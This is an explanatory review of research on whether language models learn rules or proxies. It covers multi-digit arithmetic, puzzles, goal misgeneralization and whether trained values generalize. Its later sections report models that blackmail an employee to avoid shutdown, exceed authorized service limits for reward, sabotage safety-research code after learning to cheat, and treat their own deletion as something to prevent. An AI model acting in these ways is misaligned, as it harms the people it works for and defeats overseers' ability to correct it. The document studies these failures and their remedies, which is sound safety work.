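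The researchers used 100 sums at each length. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got 90 percent of 5-digit sums right but only 39 percent of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82 percent to 0. They switched off Qwen3's separate thinking mode, so its results show how well it follows a written procedure without further reasoning.

Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct 5-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct record of the procedure. In an appendix, Barman and colleagues report no correct executions even with more lenient scoring, so the exact count is uncertain, but on either count most of the correct answers came with incorrect working.

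Across all lengths, the model removed the last digits of the two numbers correctly in more than 99.9 percent of steps. But it recorded the right answer digit in only 14.2 percent of steps and the right carry in only 49.4 percent, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 for every digit of the answer, then gave the correct sum, 96,460, on the last line, even though the steps it had written would have led to 100,000.

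The model must have reached most of its correct sums some other way, but the prompt with the rule still helped it on long numbers. At 35 digits, it got 39 percent right with the rule, 26 percent when it answered directly and 14 percent when it worked step by step in its own way. The prompt may have helped because the record kept repeating the remaining digits, which made the right pairs easier to find, even though the model didn't use the digits and carries it wrote. For the other models, the prompt with the rule almost never beat the better of the two ordinary prompts.

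In other tasks, some models do use a rule they are given. Barman and colleagues also supplied tests for geometric properties, such as checking whether *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 1 for every point in a list. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0 percent of these yes-or-no questions correctly, and nearly all its correct answers had sound derivations. OLMo-2-32B got 57.4 percent right but had sound derivations for only 17.6 percent of the questions. Because the two scores are similar, we need the derivations to tell that Qwen3-32B was mostly applying the rule and OLMo-2-32B was not.

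Training a model on the steps helps more than describing them, but it also has a limit. In another experiment, Barman and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether all the numbers in a list were positive. Networks that learned to update a running verdict after each number stayed accurate on longer lists than networks trained only on the final verdict, but their accuracy also collapsed as the lists grew.

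### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers have asked similar questions about reasoning models, which developers train to write long working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models on puzzles whose size they could gradually increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum.

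Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the models also wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers argued that carrying out a given algorithm should be much easier than finding one, so the models must have trouble following logical steps.

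Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. Lawsen correctly objected that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, six or more pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that holds three. But this doesn't explain all the river failures, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

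Lawsen's argument about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped sooner than they had to, citing an output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That would explain incomplete lists of moves, but not wrong moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times. Still, the result shows that a model can state a correct method for a puzzle it can't work through move by move.

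A small, constant error rate could produce much of the apparent collapse. Suppose a model gets each move wrong 0.5 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Reading the algorithm wouldn't help such a model, because its mistakes come from carrying out the moves. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, because the first mistake should then come at about the same move in any long puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks but before the 50th move with 12. A constant rate also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning for harder puzzles.

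### How far a small improvement goes

Akshit Sinha and colleagues drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic later in 2025. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the number of steps *H* that it can complete with a 50 percent chance of no mistakes satisfies *p*^*H* = 1/2, so

*H* = ln(1/2) / ln *p*.

*H* is about 69 at 99 percent accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9 percent. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show up on a test of single steps, makes the model's correct runs about ten times as long.

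Sinha and colleagues measured execution separately from knowledge and planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect at first.

The errors also weren't independent. Models were more likely to make new mistakes when the earlier text contained wrong totals, and larger models had the same problem. This looks more like a heuristic than a slip, because adding 7 to a wrong total is no harder than adding 7 to a right one, and a system that followed the rule should do both equally well. Reasoning models largely avoided the effect, and the best of them completed more than 1,000 steps in a single response.

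### Learning from its own answers

Most of the training methods so far need correct answers or correct steps from outside. In 2025 Nayoung Lee and colleagues let transformers produce their own training data instead. A network first learned short sums with correct answers. It then answered slightly longer ones, trained on those answers, and repeated this with longer and longer sums. In one case, a network went from 10-digit to 100-digit addition with no change to its architecture.

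This works because a network that reliably adds numbers of up to 10 digits often gets most 11-digit sums right. Mistakes can still build up as the network learns from its own wrong answers, so for harder tasks the researchers discarded suspiciously short answers or kept only those on which several separately trained networks agreed.

Agreement between networks plays a role similar to that of the community in Kripke's account, where other speakers correct anyone who departs from the usual practice. It removes mistakes that differ from one network to another. But if all the networks shared a quus-like rule, they would agree on the same wrong answers, and training on those answers would reinforce them. The final network has also trained on 100-digit sums, with answers it supplied itself, so the method extends what the network can do without showing that the first network already had the rule.

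### A card game with a changed rule

In 2025, Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They used a game in which the player must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new values.

For example, the old rule counts a king as 10, so a king, a 7, a 5 and a 4 can make 24 as (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. The new rule counts the king as 13, so a solution is (13 − 5) × (7 − 4). A model that has learned to follow the stated rule should be able to switch, but one that has learned that a king means 10 will not.

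Before the main training, the model succeeded under the changed rule 11.5 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to 15.0 percent, while fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered it to 3.4 percent. Chu and colleagues concluded that models memorize when fine-tuned and generalize when trained with reinforcement learning. The harm from fine-tuning is clear, but a model that still fails 85 percent of the time is weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught it to follow rules. They also had to do some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning so that the model would answer in a usable format.

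Later studies challenged the contrast. Hangzhan Jin and colleagues found that performance under changed conditions rises and then declines during fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning mostly recovers the loss. Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues traced much of the failure to using the same prompt throughout training, which allowed the model to ignore the prompt's instructions about the cards and still get every training example right.

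When Lin and colleagues varied the instructions during fine-tuning, the model learned to follow new instructions. Adding worked reasoning to the examples also helped with harder versions of the game, such as those with five cards. The content of the examples seems to matter at least as much as the training method. Training models on reasons for good conduct is based on the same idea.

### Does a model with a calculator have the rule?

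Tools remove most of the remaining difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sums were nearly perfect when it could run code. Together, the model and the computer come close to a procedure that works for numbers of any length, but the computer does the adding.

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues asked models to turn word problems into formulas, then apply those formulas to new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It evaluated 181 of those formulas correctly with the original range of numbers, but only 90 when the largest number in each problem had 13 digits. The model had found the structure of these 191 problems and failed only at the arithmetic, which a calculator would have done correctly every time.

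A model that sends "a + b" to a computer relies on an addition procedure that somebody else programmed. If the model instead writes a program that lines up the digits, adds each column and passes on the carry, it has stated the rule, and the computer only runs it. But the model may have recalled that program from its training text. A better test would be to request a program for an unfamiliar variant, such as addition in which each carry skips a column.

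A model that leaves the arithmetic to a calculator must still recognize when a problem requires addition, enter the right numbers and copy the answer correctly. It can do each of these by rule or by heuristic. A model that calls the calculator whenever a plus sign appears between two numbers would do well on ordinary sums, but it might not call it when the same problem is written in words, or might call it when the prompt gives the plus sign another meaning.

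Researchers could also test such a model with a faulty calculator. If the calculator returns 843 for 478 + 356, someone who understands addition can tell that the answer is wrong, because 8 + 6 = 14 and so the last digit must be 4. A model that has learned only when to use the calculator would repeat the wrong answer.

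## Do trained values and constraints fail outside their training conditions?

Good behavior in training, like correct answers to short sums, is consistent with several explanations of what a model has learned. If the model behaves worse in a new setting, it may not have learned the principle, or anything else that covers the new case. It may instead follow a proxy that was correlated with the intended goal in training, as the carry flag was correlated with the hundreds digit in Shintani's experiment. Or it may have learned the principle but apply it unreliably, as people who can add sometimes miss a carry.

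### A coin that was always on the right

A well-known example of a proxy comes from the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play the game, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

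When the researchers moved the coin, the network still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. It resembles an operand shift error, in which a model adds correctly but uses the wrong digits.

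Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in training. To find out whether the network had learned to move right or to reach the end wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The network went through it in all 114 cases, so it had learned to move right. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure, because a player running right often hits the coin by accident. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a network trained in the same way got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may have come from the network avoiding hazards better. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that the network's internal state does not represent the coin.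 If so, the network had learned the proxy of reaching the right-hand end in place of the intended goal, rather than weighing the two and choosing wrongly.

Sometimes the training data don't determine which behaviour is correct. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit its training equally well, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers intended the network to seek lines.

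### What's 6?

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collected further cases and added a condition to the definition. The system must be able to do what its designers wanted in the new setting, since otherwise its failure is a lack of skill.

Researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues about arithmetic expressions with two unknown variables. In each, the model asked the user for both values and then worked out the answer. When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before it answered 8. It could do the sum, and the prompt told it to answer once all the values were known. But every answer in the examples had followed a question, and Gopher kept to that pattern.

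In another case, a simulated player gained reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it in games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it in games of 200. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on games of 100 steps solved the problem, because these included periods without monsters. Learned behavior can therefore fail in longer episodes for the same reason that learned addition fails on longer numbers.

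These systems are old and simple, and the researchers designed many of the cases to produce the effect, so they don't show how common it is. The one example about a chatbot's values is also uncertain. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so their ratings may have favoured such advice. CoinRun's reward is written in its code, but it is often unclear what the feedback used to train values rewarded, and so whether the model learned a proxy or exactly what its training taught.

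### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards. Because the model responded properly at first, it seems to have learned a principle that it applies unreliably. Alternatively, it may have learned a proxy, such as responding safely in the kind of short exchange where such messages may have appeared in training.

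OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later described an update that reduced undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company said the updated model was over 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by another 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. A model that was already right 95 percent of the time could not improve that much on the same test, so the later test, which used conversations where the risk became clear only gradually, must have been harder. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often the updated model still fails.

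Other researchers have measured how well models keep to a user's instructions about style or format. These instructions are easier to check than values, but they are in the conversation, while trained values are in the model's weights. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations, using instructions taken from real conversations. Average accuracy fell by 26 percent between the first turn and the last when models got one instruction at the start, and by 38 percent when they got three. When the three arrived one at a time, it fell by 63 percent, partly because the models had more to follow by the end. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12 percent with one instruction and 40 percent when instructions accumulated.

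When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. Models can therefore still follow new instructions after many turns, but they follow older ones less reliably. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible explanation that Li and colleagues proposed in 2024, in which the original instruction gets less attention as the text grows. The softmax function would produce this effect, as it did when networks had to fetch one token from longer and longer rows.

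### Many requirements at once

In shorter conversations, the number of requirements matters more than the number of turns. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in conversations of 4 to 10 turns and found no effect of length. Models followed instructions from the first turn as often as recent ones. But the share of tasks where they met every format requirement fell from 33.4 percent with one requirement to 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three, while the success rate for each separate requirement hardly changed.

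This only roughly fits the independent-error model of long sums. If models met each requirement independently a third of the time, they would meet three together in about 4 percent of tasks, not 12.5 percent. Some tasks are probably easier than others, so successes tend to occur together. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) also found that models given 10 to 160 rules at once followed all of them less often as the number grew.

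In Xu and colleagues' study, models met looser requirements, such as tone or audience, 90.6 percent of the time. The average task had 6.8 of these requirements, and even the best model met all of them in only 76.5 percent of tasks. A model with a long list of principles could likewise apply each one fairly reliably and still often break at least one. A low overall score could therefore come from unreliable application, and would not show that any principle was missing.

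Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested directly whether models lose track of their constraints. Seven models wrote research proposals that had to respect five to eight fixed limits. Over six turns, the user pressed for changes, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. When asked in a separate copy of the conversation to restate the limits, the models did so with 97.3 percent accuracy. The limits were still in the text, so the models only had to find and repeat them, not remember them.

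Many final proposals stretched or broke a limit that the model had just restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9 percent of GPT-5.4's proposals and 93.4 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's. A different judge gave higher rates for every model. Most of the cases were stretches, but human raters found outright violations in 36.6 percent of proposals written under pressure and 7.7 percent of those written in a single turn. Adherence fell less when the user only wrote "Continue", so the pressure mattered more than the number of turns.

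This is good evidence that the models apply rules unreliably. They could state a rule that they did not follow, like a model that can write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but makes wrong moves. Some of the stretches may be more defensible, though, since a person could reasonably take a request for one more component as permission to relax the original limits.

### From answering questions to acting

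Many tests of a model's values describe a short imaginary situation and ask what the model would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that the answers poorly predict what the same model will do as an agent, a system that uses tools and acts over many steps. The test states the important facts and often offers a few fixed choices, while an agent may have to piece together the same facts from emails, chats and files, and has far more possible actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary, but Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which behaved badly in some scenarios with tools.

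Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* whether safe behavior is harder to generalize to new tasks than skill. They trained agents to imitate either a teacher that did its tasks safely or one that ignored safety, then measured how much each agent's actions differed from its teacher's.

In one setting, a small network flew a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher avoided forbidden areas, and another flew in a way that could cope with disturbances such as wind gusts. In the other setting, a 1-billion-weight Llama-3.2 model learned customer-management tasks from GPT-5.2. The safe teacher followed requirements such as notifying the user before saving personal information.

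| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Customer management | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer management | Follows safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |

In both settings, the agents imitated safe teachers almost as well as unsafe ones on the tasks they had trained on, but much less well on new tasks. Slutzky and colleagues explain this by how sharply the right action changes with the task. If *f* gives the right action for each task, its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

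(change in *f*) / (change in the task)

over all pairs of tasks. Suppose a forbidden area lies between the quadcopter and its target. Moving the target slightly can switch the best route from the left of the area to the right, whereas a pilot that ignored the area would barely change course. A long carry has a similar effect in addition.

Slutzky and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of control problems, safety requirements can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily many times larger. In some cases their theorem doesn't guarantee an increase, but their estimates from simulations were consistently larger.

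The agents seem to have learned what safety required in particular tasks without learning how it depends on the task, so this is the best example here of a model failing to learn the underlying principle. But the researchers measured how far the agents' actions were from the teacher's, and a larger distance does not always mean more danger. They also studied only imitation and used a very small language model.

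### When breaking the rule pays

Agents can also learn from the results of their own actions. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, to complete office and computing tasks. In one kind of task, the model could use an outside service up to an authorized limit. The instructions stated the limit, and the model could do the required work within it. But exceeding the limit let it get more work done, which earned more reward than any permitted method.

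Shen trained one version with only the reward for work, and another with an added penalty for breaking a rule at any point in the task. The table shows the results on one set of tasks. A "profitable violation" is a rule violation that earned more than any permitted method could.

| | Before training | Reward for work only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations under the limit | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
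| Tasks completed without violations under the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done when permission was wider (maximum 1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Training on work alone made the model more capable but less likely to stay within its limits. It had learned a proxy, the amount of work done, for a different reason than in CoinRun. The training data clearly distinguished permitted work from forbidden work, but the reward favoured the forbidden kind. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded forbidden work in this way, profitable violations reached 97.9 percent on one kind of task after longer training.

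The version trained with the penalty had learned to do more than avoid the outside service. In one pair of tasks that differed only in what was authorized, it made 9 requests under the stricter limit and 17 under the looser one, without breaking either. Its violations also stayed below the other version's when Shen reworded the limits or applied them to each account separately. A model that had only learned to react to particular words would probably have failed at least one of these tests.

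The training also helped on workflows the model had not seen, in which the evidence required before publishing a result changed partway through. The model completed 89.1 percent of these tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1 percent for the version trained on work alone. When an approval created new duties, the rates fell to 62.5 and 27.1 percent, respectively. The model still broke the rules in more than a third of these harder cases, which suggests it had learned part of a principle and applied it unreliably.

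Shen's results are compatible with those of Slutzky and colleagues. On the workflows with changing evidence, both of Shen's trained versions completed all the work, so their skill carried over fully but their compliance only partly. The results show that safe conduct can extend to new tasks, but they also fit the view that it extends less easily than skill.

### Working in a team

A model's conduct can change even when the task stays the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that all used the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating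 enough of the 100 test patients to reach 95 percent, at $4,000 each, would exceed the budget, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

Programs built by teams of agents usually caught fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 points lower for Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaves on another task.

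Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. The explanation was weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

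These models must have the principle, since the same weights made safer choices when one agent did the whole job. They applied it inconsistently, depending on whether safety seemed to be part of their assigned role. Staying within that role is often right, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do harm. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably fix the problem. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

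### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad conduct can change its behaviour in unrelated areas, which suggests that models don't learn only narrow patterns. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of eight questions, about 20 percent of its answers showed misaligned behaviour, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

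The flawed code alone did not make the fine-tuned model broadly misaligned, because the misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same code for a computer security class. The model seems to have generalized the attitude to the user that the examples suggested, rather than a habit of writing insecure code.

This is another case of underspecification, because "write insecure code" and "act against the user" both fit the training examples. The model learned at least part of the broader pattern. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues later studied why, using models fine-tuned on harmful advice in a single area, such as medicine. They could limit the bad advice to that area only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training led to the broad change, which fitted the examples more efficiently and was more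 stable. The network that checked all twenty bits also learned the broader rule.

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity that could explain why the change was so broad. The direction was associated with morally bad characters in text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened it, and changing it directly made the model more or less misaligned. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's conduct. A representation of character shared by many kinds of answer resembles the small group of neurons that Llama reuses for sums and months, where a single change affects every task that depends on those neurons.

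Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence against the view that models learn only narrow heuristics about how to behave, but it doesn't show that they reliably learn principles. Betley's model still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions, so it had not learned a consistent rule of acting badly.

Corrections can also generalise less widely than the misconduct they target. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research in 12 percent of tests. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but its misaligned behaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

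## What makes trained values extend to new situations?

Anthropic's Claude 4 models also behaved better in conversation than as agents. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models from several developers on fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that the employee planning to shut it down is having an affair. Claude and other models sometimes threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traced this behaviour to gaps in Claude 4's training and compared several ways of filling them.

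### What Claude 4's training left out

The researchers considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered situations of this kind. In the third case, the model would have fallen back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text, which includes plenty of science fiction in which AIs turn on people.

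They concluded that the third cause was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of chats without tools. Further reinforcement learning made models behave better in the dilemmas, which is evidence against the first cause. It is weaker evidence against the second, because this further training used only tasks about avoiding harm.

Another experiment supports the idea of a gap. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were useless for answering them. Models trained on a mixture that included these versions improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas.

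### Right actions with and without reasons

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests helped only a little. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 conversations in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, and kept only those in which the AI declined to act unethically. After training, Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22 to 15 percent.

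The researchers then added an instruction to the prompt, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, generated new answers, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI again declined the unethical option, but it more often discussed its values and why that option was wrong. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3 percent. Both sets of examples showed the right action, so the action alone can't explain the difference.

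In a third set, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses an earlier accident, suggests ways to speed up approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

| Training examples | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
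|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| AI faces a similar dilemma and declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI declines and discusses its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| AI declines and discusses its values | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Claude wrote the advice examples in several steps, the last of which was to compare each conversation with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why) and rewrite the answer to fit. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 percent, an increase within the margin of error.

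The advice format therefore had little effect by itself, but the content of the answers mattered a great deal. However, rewriting an answer can change its tone, detail and recommendation as well as its reasons, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas close to the tests made much less difference to that result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence. As with Shintani's repairs to a tiny adding network, good scores on cases like those in training don't measure generalization.

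Anthropic designed the training, the constitution and the tests in this study. The researchers acknowledge that the tests could miss situations in which Claude would do serious harm, and that most of the experiments used the company's small and medium-sized models.

### Learning a constitution from documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching the constitution more directly. They continued a base model's pretraining on Claude-written documents discussing the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. After general chat training, the model blackmailed in 19 percent of tests, compared with 65 percent without the documents and stories.

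A model could learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Across many versions of the model, those that answered more factual questions about the constitution correctly also tended to blackmail less. This suggests that the training affected more than recall, although both could have improved simply because some versions were trained on more documents. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

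### The same demonstrations, different values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations can determine which value a model learns when several fit the same examples. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect valuing either affordable things or American things.

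Before this fine-tuning, each copy trained on documents about its own model spec, a statement like Claude's constitution. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. The researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The first copy preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The cheese examples were the same for both, so the documents must have made the difference. The documents also had less effect without the cheese examples. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to say that the preference came from the value, because including both in the same documents was not enough.

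This is the clearest case of underspecification in trained values, because the researchers knew of two values that fit the examples and could steer the model to either. Networks trained on the same sums learned different ways of adding, often just because they started with different random weights.

Li and colleagues then used the email dilemmas to test a spec about self-preservation. They fine-tuned models on chats in which an assistant reasoned about the spec and followed it. They midtrained some of these models on documents first. The table shows the rates of misaligned behaviour.

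| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same chats | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to reach the same result. But Qwen3-32B came close to zero without any documents when it had up to 80,000 chats that included reasoning. Explanations may partly make up for a shortage of examples, though a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

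The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules instead, making it about as long as the spec with reasons. Both longer specs led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes used a rule to justify harm, for example by treating their own deletion as an irreversible action that the rule required them to prevent. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with subrules and 2 percent with reasons.

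### Rules explained but never demonstrated

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) independently retested the models that Li and colleagues had released. They measured misaligned behaviour rates of 3.3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 10.7 percent for Qwen3, close to the published 5 and 7 percent. They then built a new setting, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. A charter ranks the crews by qualifications and by how little work they have had, and doesn't mention price. A dispatcher who cared only about profit would choose the cheapest crew.

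Researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. That figure dropped to 13 percent when they changed 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, so that the cheapest crew was chosen over the one the charter favoured. In conversation, the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as much as before.

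The changed examples removed the ambiguity, because seeking profit fitted all 8,192 examples and following the charter no longer did. The failure of midtraining may therefore be less severe than it looks. Varying 2 percent of the levels in CoinRun also had a large effect, though a welcome one. Still, a developer can't promise that a large training set contains no bad examples, so a principle that 164 of them can displace offers limited protection. The result also confirms that a model can recite and endorse a principle it doesn't act on.

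Another experiment tested whether models would follow rules that fine-tuning had not demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 percent of the time if it had trained on the charter documents and 19 percent if it had trained on unrelated ones. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. The researchers ran most conditions only once, and AI developers may have better training methods, but these models clearly learned more from examples of a rule being applied than from descriptions of it.

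### Reasoning from a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in December 2024, trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The model first answers requests with the relevant safety policy in its prompt and writes out how the policy applies. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the policy unprompted. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a second model to score its answers against the policy.

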